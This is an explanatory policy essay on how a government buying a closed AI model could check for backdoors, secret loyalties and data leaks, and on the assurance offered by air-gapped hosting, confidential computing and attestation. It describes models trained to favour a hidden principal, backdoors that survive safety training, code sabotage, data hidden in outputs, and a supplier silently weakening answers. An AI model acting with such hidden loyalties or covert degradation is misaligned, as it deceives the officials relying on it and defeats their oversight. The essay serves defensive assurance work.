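# How a foreign government could check that a closed AI model has no backdoors and leaks no data

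## What a buying government needs to know about a closed model

The developer of a closed AI model sells access to it but does not release the model itself. Many of the most capable language models are closed, so a government that wants one for translation, intelligence analysis or writing software has to buy access from a company, often in another country. The buyer sends text and gets text back but cannot inspect the model, and most of what it knows about the system comes from the seller.

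A buying government needs evidence that would justify trusting a closed model even though the supplier, or the home government with legal power over it, may be the party the buyer fears. The more officials use a model, the more harm it could do if compromised. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report written for the United States, cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It warns that a compromised model used in government could play down an adversary's strength in intelligence assessments, insert hidden weaknesses into critical software, or bias the briefings that policymakers read. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for signals intelligence and cyber security, already tells company boards to consider foreign ownership, control or influence when they rely on a particular AI vendor.

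### What the supplier controls

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The model learns them from patterns in its training data. A programmer can read conventional software line by line and see what it will do, but cannot do the same with a list of weights.

A model's weights need serving software to run. This software loads the weights onto chips, takes in each request, passes the text to the model and sends back the answer. It can also run a classifier (a separate AI system that flags certain requests) or send a flagged request to a different model. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that instructs the model how to behave, and users often never see it. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to search the web, run code, open files or send messages.

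A supplier can change a model's behaviour, for better or worse, without changing its original weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products that share the same underlying weights but behave differently in biology and cybersecurity, because Fable 5 has extra safeguards around it. When tests found weaker answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic addressed them largely by rewriting the system prompt of its chat site.

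When a government uses a model over the internet, the supplier holds the weights, the serving software, the classifiers and any instructions it adds. The government controls its own questions, documents and instructions, and chooses which tools to connect. It has black-box access, which means it can only send inputs and read outputs. The supplier can change any of the parts it holds between requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because models and the software around them change constantly.

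### Three claims to check

A buying government wants to check that the model has no hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, that the government's data do not leak, and that the model its experts examined is the one its officials are using. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Harmless weights can run on software that copies every prompt, and a system that leaks no data can still give slanted advice on one subject. Even a careful inspection of the weights is of little use if the supplier then serves different ones.

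Security engineers would class the claim about data as a matter of confidentiality, the secrecy of information, and the other two as matters of integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. They think government and industry have paid too little attention to integrity. One attack that worries them is the model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They propose checking the model's weights against a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. This works well for a company guarding against intruders, but a foreign customer also needs to know who computes the hash and on which machine, because a hash reported by the supplier is just another claim by the supplier.

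### Backdoors, sleeper agents and secret loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. The trigger can be an odd string of characters or ordinary context. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that introduces subtle weaknesses when it picks up clues that it is working on US government software, and a drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield. A model that behaves normally in testing but differently once its trigger appears is called a sleeper agent. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, which is meant to remove bad behaviour.

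A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. Researchers call the beneficiary the principal.

Banerjee and Aarne rank the possibilities by sophistication. The least sophisticated is systematic ideological bias, such as a lean towards the Chinese Communist Party in everything the model writes. It worries them least because it is always present, so an evaluator can find it by asking about politics repeatedly. They admit that agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder, and a government's judgment of neutrality easily becomes political itself. Basic backdoors are already feasible, and they are harder to find because they can lie dormant during an evaluation. The highest level is sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for an attacker across all sorts of situations, choosing its own methods and needing no specific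 trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them in the near future. They treat sabotage, which just makes a model worse at its job, separately and expect performance tests to catch it fairly easily.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an ICML paper, uses a broader definition of loyalty. It counts a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The model does not have to scheme. By that definition the threat already exists, because researchers have trained such loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts favouring one politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of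 test conversations in which the user already held views that would help that politician if acted on, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user did not. They call this loyalty narrow because it benefits a single actor in a limited range of circumstances. Unlike a standard backdoor, it does not produce a fixed response to a fixed trigger.

Searching for a backdoor means guessing at a trigger, which could be almost anything. When searching for a loyalty, a buying government can start from a list of those who might benefit, and it usually has a fair idea who belongs on it. But knowing the name helped only modestly in Lamerton and Roger's tests.

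### Data the supplier sees, and data it takes

A government that uses a closed model over the internet has to send the supplier its questions and any attached documents, because the supplier's machines process them to produce an answer. The supplier may also keep them. Customers who wanted Fable 5 had to accept that their data would be retained for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, defends this condition as a way to make malicious use visible. A buyer can read such a condition before signing, and can decline or negotiate.

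Governments also write rules for this kind of data. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, Australia's government security manual has included a control since March 2026 against using an organisation's data to train or improve AI models without the informed and explicit consent of the data's owners. Such a control is useful when a supplier intends to comply, but it does not let a buyer check whether the supplier does. Nor does it protect the buyer if the supplier's home government has the legal power to demand whatever the supplier has stored.

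Data exfiltration is the transfer of the user's data to a party not authorised to have it. A buying government has two routes to worry about. First, the serving software can copy prompts and send them elsewhere. Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal this, even if the inspector understood every one of them. Second, the model itself can send data out through its tools. An assistant with permission to read files and open web pages could, in principle, send a file's contents to a website, and a backdoored assistant might do so only for certain files. Removing the model's tools and network connection closes this second route, whatever is in the weights.

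The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Risk Assessment Guidance* lists unauthorised bulk data exfiltration among the threats from vendors that a foreign government can direct, alongside sabotage and intellectual property theft. The guidance covers technology purchases in general, but the worry about exfiltration is, if anything, greater for AI, because officials tend to put the problem they are trying to work out into the prompt.

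### When the supplier may be the adversary

Most published work on compromised models treats the supplier as a defender. Banerjee and Aarne describe a company targeted by hostile states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups, with its own government helping to organise the defence. They propose securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. The first two measures take place almost entirely inside the supplier's operation.

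A government buying a closed model from abroad has to treat the supplier's home government as a possible threat. That government has more power over the supplier than any other state, and it doesn't need to break in if it can give the supplier an order. The Department of Home Affairs says a foreign government can direct a vendor through ownership, domestic law or outside influence. People inside the company can also be a threat. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who often have the authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. The research organisation Forethought, writing about how a small group could use AI to seize power, considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk for planting secret loyalties, ahead of foreign adversaries.

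The evidence is worth less to the buyer because all of it passes through the company under suspicion, including training records, test results, signed fingerprints and even the copy of the model that an inspector receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Current audits reach the lowest level at best.

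A supplier arguably has strong reasons not to tamper with a model. A company caught planting a backdoor would presumably lose its foreign customers, and a state caught tampering harms its diplomatic relations. I think these consequences would deter crude or frequent abuse if detection were likely.

 Without some way for buyers to check, it is not likely, and the deterrent weakens accordingly.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

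On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted a passage from it about customers who used the model for "frontier LLM development", the building of leading-edge language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. When requests touched on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), Fable 5 would visibly hand over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When requests were about building frontier models, Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively, and Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

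Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small set of weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

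Some press accounts got this wrong, judging by the original wording. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described a silent switch to a less capable model, and WinBuzzer (2026) described the targets as suspected distillation requests.

The measure drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who called it "secret sabotage", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". thezvi, who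 had more sympathy for Anthropic's aims, thought the measure did its damage by making customers suspicious. Even if it affects only 0.03% of queries, if many customers worry that theirs are among them, every odd answer about machine learning starts to look like sabotage. In the same post, thezvi adds in Anthropic's favour that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways its users cannot see.

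Anthropic imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from reducing that lead, for example by optimising adversaries' chips. The company said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

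Within two days Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would keep the restriction but no longer conceal it. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers connecting their own software would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, describing the earlier version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

Anthropic published the policy on the day of release but did not tell users each time it took effect. The policy was a backdoor only in a loose sense, and it was not a secret loyalty. It is not evidence that other suppliers do the same, but it shows that a supplier had the means to weaken answers on chosen subjects without telling the customer. Anthropic gave its home country's strategic position as one of its reasons. The public found out about the policy because Anthropic published it. Banerjee and Aarne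 expect performance tests to expose a degraded model, but a general test would probably have missed this degradation because it applied to so few requests from so few organisations. An inspector with only the main weights could not have seen a modified prompt.

Shortly after the US government barred foreign nationals from the same models, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that American allies will not adopt a model whose developer can silently throttle it.

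### Five answers

There are five main views on what would give a buying government assurance. Supporters of on-premises deployment would run the model on the government's own air-gapped machines, so that data have no network route out whatever the model does. Advocates of confidential computing rely on chips that keep data sealed during processing and sign a report of which software is running. Proponents of structured access would have outside inspectors examine the model, under conditions the supplier sets, and report what they find. Sceptics of these arrangements would buy only open-weight models or models made in their own country. Some researchers look to arms control, where inspectors have worked on using devices that show only a yes or no to confirm facts about secret objects, such as warheads.

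## Running the model on the government's own premises

A model can pass a secret to a foreign power only if something links that power to the machine running the model, such as a cable, a radio signal, a memory stick or a person. Supporters of on-premises deployment conclude that a government that controls the building, the network and the staff can block these links without understanding the model's weights.

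An air gap, meaning no network connection between a system and the outside world, blocks every backdoor that relies on sending data over a network, including those nobody has thought of, whether or not the supplier is honest. It is easier to check than the model itself, because network engineers can trace every cable in a room, while weights are hard to read and triggers are hard to guess. It also removes much of the legal risk, because the supplier receives no prompts that it could hand over to its home government. The installed version stays in place unless somebody in the building replaces it, so the supplier cannot adjust the model from one request to the next, as Anthropic could with the hidden safeguards in Fable 5.

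How much of this protection a buyer gets depends on how involved the supplier remains, which varies a lot among products sold as "sovereign".

### What suppliers sell

The supplier keeps the most control when it runs a data centre inside the buyer's country or region, as the American cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) does in Germany with its European Sovereign Cloud. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*, reports that AWS processes requests to Google's Gemma 4 models only at its Brandenburg location, and that AWS staff living in the European Union handle daily operations and support. AWS says its operators cannot see prompts or answers and that it keeps neither by default, though it may retain some data for certain models to detect abuse. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, not a closed one, but it illustrates the arrangement. The buyer knows where the machines are and who works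 there, but still has to trust AWS's claim that its operators cannot see prompts or answers.

OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme of partnerships with foreign governments. In the programme's security terms, OpenAI says that no person or organisation will get access to its models without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. It also says it works closely with the US government, including the officials who oversee export controls. That may reassure US officials, but it won't reassure a buyer whose main worry is the US government.

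In Germany, a local company would provide the cloud for an American model. OpenAI (2025) announced a service for the German public sector with the software company SAP, whose subsidiary Delos Cloud will support it using Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP (2025) expects the service to reach millions of public employees, and Verdict reports that SAP intends to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) for AI work in Germany.

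Google Cloud Dedicated goes further in keeping the supplier's staff out. An independent local company (S3NS in France) runs a separate copy of Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud, the local operator alone controls logins and the cryptographic keys that the rest of the system's security depends on. It builds all the components from source code, decides what goes into production, and reviews everything that passes between Google and the site. Google's ordinary operators have no direct access. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has granted the S3NS service its SecNumCloud qualification. That should count for more with a buyer than the vendor's own description, because a government agency checked the service.

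Google has not yet put Gemini, its closed model, on this service. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), citing the trade publication Channel Insider, reports that Google plans to do so but has given no date. The local operator could keep the system running for up to 12 months with no link to Google, and could block updates. Customers or the local partner could also hold the root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. Google has warned its partners that future deployments in France and similar places will need specific approval, and has told them not to promise customers that existing qualifications will carry over. The caution seems right, because building from source lets a French engineer read the serving software but does not help them check the weights.

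Google sells Gemini for air-gapped sites through Google Distributed Cloud. It became generally available there in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). By October 2026 customers could get Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google recommends for quick responses (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*). Google surveys the site and designs the system, and a hardware company ships the racks. The installation then needs no connection to Google, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google Cloud's datasheet, *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Buyers should check that the contract names the air-gapped version, because Google also offers a "connected" version and manages its software throughout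 its life (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

In the air-gapped version, customers manage their own encryption keys, which are stored in hardware security modules, devices built to protect keys. Google Cloud shares its instructions for controlling those keys only with approved operating partners, so a government would have to ask who can do what with the keys.

SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies among the early adopters. One of them, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, plans to build AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) for national security work. Its deputy chief executive said in Google's launch announcement that the centre had helped shape the product's roadmap and validate the deployment. Few buyers will get to look that closely, but the statement includes no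 test results.

Microsoft has a comparable offer. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, says "qualified customers" can run large models on their own hardware with no outside connection, and Microsoft will support deployment, updates and the system's health. The announcement does not name the models, so a government that wants a particular closed one would have to ask whether Microsoft can supply it.

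### One request behind an air gap

Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry asks an air-gapped model to summarise diplomatic cables about a border negotiation.

1. The analyst types the question, which travels over the ministry's own network to a server in the same building. With an online service, the supplier would receive the question and could also see when it came and from which customer. A ministry's sudden interest in one stretch of border can itself be a secret. The air gap keeps all of this from the supplier.
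2. Search software finds the relevant cables and adds extracts to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In Google's version, which was still in preview in October 2026, the index and the exchange both stay inside the perimeter, according to Lagonsin. Isolation matters more here than for the question, since the cables contain far more than the analyst typed.
3. Serving software chooses a model and a chip to handle the request, and logs the call. Online, this software could copy the prompt to another company's server or pass it to a model outside the country. Behind the gap it can copy the prompt only to disks in the building. It can still follow any instructions that came with it when the ministry installed it.
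4. The weights turn the prompt into an answer. The supplier cannot change them that morning or slip a new instruction into the system prompt. But if the weights contain a backdoor and one of the cables contains its trigger, the backdoor activates just as it would anywhere else.
5. If the ministry has given the model tools, it may open more files, run code or write to a database. An attempt to send a file to a website fails because there is no route out. An attempt to alter a file inside the building succeeds if the model has permission to do so.
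6. The summary appears on the analyst's screen and a copy may remain in the logs. Nobody outside can read either until somebody carries it out.

The gap does its work at almost every step on the way in and out. It does nothing about the quality of the summary.

### Updates, support and other ways through

Air-gapped software still needs updates, which come from the supplier. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes the procedure for the appliance version of its air-gapped product. Staff download a package to a laptop with internet access, check Google's digital signature on it, copy it to a USB drive and carry it to the isolated machine, where they check the signature again. A single command then upgrades the management software, the services, the operating systems, the storage and the network switch. An update can therefore replace almost all the software the buyer examined at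 delivery.

A valid signature shows that the package came from Google and that nobody has altered it since. This protects well against a stranger tampering with the download, but not against the supplier itself or an order from the supplier's government. It also doesn't show that an update matches something inspectors have examined. The supplier also has some control over which signatures the machine accepts. Google Cloud's *Rotate package validation certificate* tells customers to replace the certificate used to verify Google's signing keys when a release notice or an on-screen warning calls for it.

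A government could refuse updates for a while, but known flaws would then remain unfixed. Even in an air-gapped installation, the tool that scans software for such flaws needs periodic updates. The release notes for Google's air-gapped product list more than fifty versions. A customer does not have to install them all, but a government that wants to examine each version before installing it will have to keep doing so for as long as it uses the product.

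The air gap limits what a malicious update can achieve. A corrupted package can bring in a worse model or a new backdoor, but it cannot send data back over a network, so the sender does not know whether it worked. This protection weakens if someone later plugs the USB drive back into the connected laptop, because the drive can then carry data out.

When the system fails, someone has to diagnose the fault, and the logs that engineers want may contain prompts. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* divides the work among infrastructure operators, platform administrators and application operators, and leaves each organisation to define the roles. A ministry with too few specialists may have a supplier-approved contractor run the infrastructure, which would bring back some of the dependence that on-site hosting was meant to remove.

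The word "air-gapped" in a product's name does not guarantee an air gap either. Google's manual for the product has chapters on virtual private networks and on links to external networks. Customers have good reasons to want these, such as joining two government data centres, but each link adds a route by which data could leave, and the buyer's own engineers have to know where it leads.

Data could also leak through the model's outputs, because officials use them elsewhere. A summary goes into a briefing, a translation goes to an ally, and code goes onto another machine. If a compromised model hid information in its output, officials would carry that information out of the isolated system. This channel is much narrower than a network connection, since someone outside would have to get hold of the output and know what to look for, but disconnecting the system from the network does not close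 it.

### Harm that needs no connection

A compromised model could do some of the damage that Banerjee and Aarne fear, such as slanting an intelligence assessment, without leaking any data. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models also worked through conversation alone.

Software is probably the hardest case. Sambi advertises agents that write code and analyse data entirely within the customer's perimeter, and many buyers will want them. But code written behind an air gap often ends up on connected machines. Suppose the model puts a subtle weakness into a program, and officials review the code, perhaps not closely enough, and install it on a connected server. An outsider can then exploit the weakness there, even though the model never sent anything out.

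Supporters of isolation can reply that it makes sabotage cruder, because a saboteur who cannot reach the model has to decide in advance what it should do and when, and cannot watch the results or call off the attack. Testers can also spend months on a frozen version without the supplier changing it, which they could not count on with an online service. Google's platform also runs open models, including those of the French company Mistral, so analysts could put the same question to a model from a different supplier.

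These advantages are real, but they fall short of the original claim. A backdoor needs no signal over a network, because its trigger can arrive in any document the ministry gives the model. An isolated ministry also sees only its own conversations, whereas with an online model another customer might notice a strange pattern. A government can stop a model from sending secrets over a network without understanding the model, but before acting on what it writes, the government needs either some understanding of it or a good way to check its answers.

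How much isolation helps therefore depends on the job. It deals with most of the danger when the model translates secret documents and a second translator can check a sample, but it leaves the worst of the danger in place when the model writes software that will run on connected systems.

### The supplier's fear of theft

Suppliers object to placing weights abroad because weights are files that can be copied. Anyone who copies them gets the result of very expensive training, can run the model without paying, and can try to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall a copy. The supplier also cannot watch for theft at an air-gapped site, where the people best placed to steal the weights are the customer's own staff, including any spies from another country among them.

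Weights are not safe at home either. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how the United States could get its AI developers to improve their security. They studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then compared four options:

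- Mandatory government standards would give a high level of security. This is the option with the best chance of protecting developers from hostile states.
- Authorisation for companies that want to sell to the US government would give a medium level.
- Certification run by the industry would give a medium-low level.
- Self-regulation, with some voluntary cooperation with government, would give a low level.

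At the time, some companies had made voluntary commitments, but RAND's researchers doubted that self-regulation was adequate. If an American developer may struggle to keep a foreign intelligence service out of its own offices, it has reason to worry about a copy of its model on someone else's premises. In some countries, the defence ministry could well guard secrets better than a technology company does, but the supplier has no easy way to find out.

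RAND's mandatory option would rely on audits, in-person inspections and government penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system). Extending those checks to a foreign ministry's air-gapped site would mean letting American inspectors into a facility that the ministry isolated to keep outsiders out. Most ministries would presumably refuse. The supplier would then have to take the customer's word about security, just as the customer complains of having to take the supplier's.

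A supplier can limit its losses by not installing its best models on a foreign government's premises. OpenAI says that some advanced models may pose risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". So a government that insists on an isolated system may have to accept a weaker model than it could use online, or wait longer for a new one.

The industry uses protected hardware to guard against theft of a model's weights. The weights stay encrypted except inside a secure enclave, an area of the chip that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" among its protections. IT-Online says that when Gemini runs on customers' premises, confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips prevents anyone from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and prevents unauthorised people from accessing the model's sensitive code. This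 description is promotional and comes from the companies selling the system.

If the protection works as described, it stops the government from stealing the weights, but it also stops the government's experts from examining them unless the supplier agrees to open the seal. Without that agreement, the government would have only black-box access to the model, even though it would run in the government's own building on machines under its guard.

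## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing protects the supplier's model weights from the government that hosts them, and can also protect the government's documents from the supplier. Both parties send their secrets in encrypted form to a secure enclave inside a chip. The chip decrypts them only within the enclave, where the model runs, and the answer comes out encrypted for the person who asked.

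An enclave or something like it is necessary because computing an answer takes full access to the question, the weights and the output, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular. Cryptography offers alternatives in principle. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read, but the white paper describes it as too immature for large models. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, but it slows the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. (TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is the industry's term for an enclave.) Recent enclaves can hold an entire virtual machine, so developers can run fairly ordinary software in them.

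The best argument for enclaves is that they require little trust between the two sides. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system of the machine it runs on, and they let each party count the others as attackers. This fits a ministry that suspects its supplier. The supplier never holds readable prompts, so the ministry does not have to rely on a promise not to keep them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a subpoena then cannot extract users' queries from the provider, and that a thief who wants the weights has to break the same protections that guard the queries. The supplier therefore has a commercial reason to want strong protections. The ministry could also use a large, current model in a big data centre, which an air gap may rule out.

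### From the chip's key to the model's key

All this depends on the ministry confirming remotely that it is talking to a real enclave running the right software. The procedure for this is called remote attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general architecture for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the document as guidance.

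In remote attestation, the Attester is the machine that has to prove what it is running. It produces Evidence, which a Verifier checks. A Relying Party acts on the Verifier's result, for instance by sending a secret. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the hashes that acceptable software should have. When a ministry uses a closed model, the server is the Attester, and the supplier and the ministry are both Relying Parties. The supplier has to decide whether to release its weights to the server, and the ministry has to decide whether to send it a document.

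The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

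As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. Engineers call these hashes measurements. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. No layer can rewrite the record of itself, because the layer below made that record and protected it.

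The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it. An operator might pass off an old report as a new one, so the party asking for the report supplies a random number that must appear in it. An operator might also show a genuine report from one machine while running another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys at start-up and includes the public key in the report. Only the enclave described in the report can decrypt messages encrypted with that key.

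The Verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurements against the expected hashes. A match shows that the software is a particular file, but not what that file does. To establish that, Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and so an identical hash. The ministry's engineers can read the source, build it themselves and compare the hashes. If only the supplier can build the program, the engineers cannot rule out that the supplier added code that copies prompts. The chip also runs some closed firmware beneath this software, for which everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

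A key server releases the key to the weights only when everything matches, and encrypts it so that only the enclave can use it. Without the key, the weights are an unreadable file on the server and the model cannot run. Birkholz and colleagues list this among their standard uses of attestation, describing a company that protects a machine-learning model on devices it has sold against attackers including "potentially the customer themselves". The ministry protects its document the same way, encrypting it to the enclave's public key only after its own check has succeeded.

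An air-gapped site cannot contact a key server at the supplier's offices. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant that needs no outside connection because the key service runs inside the enclave, but this variant is harder to build.

A ministry learns more from attestation if it runs the Verifier itself. In the IETF architecture's passport model, the machine obtains a certificate from a Verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. If that Verifier belongs to the supplier, the ministry learns only that the supplier has approved its own machine. In the background-check model, the Relying Party, here the ministry, receives the raw Evidence and passes it to a Verifier it trusts, which can be its own.

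### GPUs and the cost in speed

Early enclaves protected a small area of a central processor, but large models run on GPUs, and data sent from the processor to a GPU leaves the processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes this mode in the company's newer Blackwell chips. Each GPU has a signing key fused into it at manufacture. A verifier checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements, and the machine receives the key to the model only if both pass. The confidential mode can cover up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them.

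Groups outside NVIDIA have also built or tested systems that combine confidential computing on the processor and the GPU. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a chat system in which the user's computer requires attestation from both the processor and the H100 before it sends any text. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports a technical evaluation of a similar combination on Google's cloud, with Intel processors. The evaluation found that the basic guarantees worked as intended, but it also found weaknesses that need fixing.

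Some AI chips have no confidential mode. A supplier can still give the processor's enclave sole control of such a chip, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the enclave and the chip.

Confidential computing now slows a model only slightly. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on its HGX B300 system with the confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced the number of tokens (word fragments) produced per second by 1.0% to 3.6% with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, and by 2.0% to 7.5% with inputs of about 1,000 tokens, depending on how many requests arrived at once. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is therefore toward the favourable end of its results, but even the largest slowdown would matter little to a ministry. Longer inputs are slowed less because much of the overhead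 is the same for each batch of work sent to the GPU, whatever the batch's size. Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to each request.

Model size is a more serious constraint. Trask and colleagues expect that testing the largest models will need clusters of many protected machines, and they list that testing as future work. A buyer should ask whether the model it wants runs under these protections, not just a smaller model from the same family.

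### A ministry's document in an enclave

Suppose a ministry wants a summary of a confidential draft treaty. The model belongs to a foreign supplier and runs in an enclave at a cloud company independent of both. The ministry encrypts the draft on its own computers, and the draft stays encrypted until it reaches the enclave.

| Step | Who can read the weights | Who can read the draft and summary | What the cloud company sees |
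|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier uploads the encrypted weights | Supplier | Ministry | An encrypted file |
| The enclave starts and the chip signs a report | Supplier | Ministry | The report, which contains no secrets |
| The supplier checks the report and releases the key to the weights | Supplier, enclave | Ministry | An encrypted key |
| The ministry checks the report and sends the draft | Supplier, enclave | Ministry, enclave | Encrypted text, its size and its time of arrival |
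| The model writes the summary | Supplier, enclave | Ministry, enclave | Encrypted memory |
| The summary goes back to the ministry | Supplier, enclave | Ministry, enclave | Encrypted text, its size and its time of departure |
| The enclave shuts down and its memory key disappears | Supplier | Ministry | The encrypted weights |

If encryption is end to end, the supplier cannot read the draft at any step, the ministry cannot read the weights, and the cloud company can read neither. The cloud company does learn when the ministry sends something long. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a cheaper arrangement in which the cloud company decrypts the text on arrival and forwards it to the enclave. The cloud company can then read everything the ministry sends, and a vendor could still truthfully advertise that the model runs in an enclave.

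If the chip is sound, the signed report proves the following:

- A genuine chip from the named manufacturer signed the report, in response to this request.
- The machine had its memory protection on and its debugging features off.
- The measured software has exactly the hashes listed.
- The key with which the ministry encrypts its draft belongs to this enclave.

The list omits the identity of the weights because whether attestation covers it depends on the design. In the white paper's reference design, the program in the enclave is a general-purpose loader that starts before it receives the weights. The loader can run many different models, and its measurement is the same for all of them. A ministry that wants to know which model answered needs a system that also hashes the weights and includes that hash in the report.

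*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an existing Microsoft service of this kind, whose published attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Such a service would matter in a case like Fable 5, where Anthropic planned to alter some customers' prompts without telling them. End-to-end encryption prevents software outside the enclave from reading or rewriting a prompt. Software inside the enclave could still do so, but only if it was part of the approved version, where an auditor with the source code could find it.

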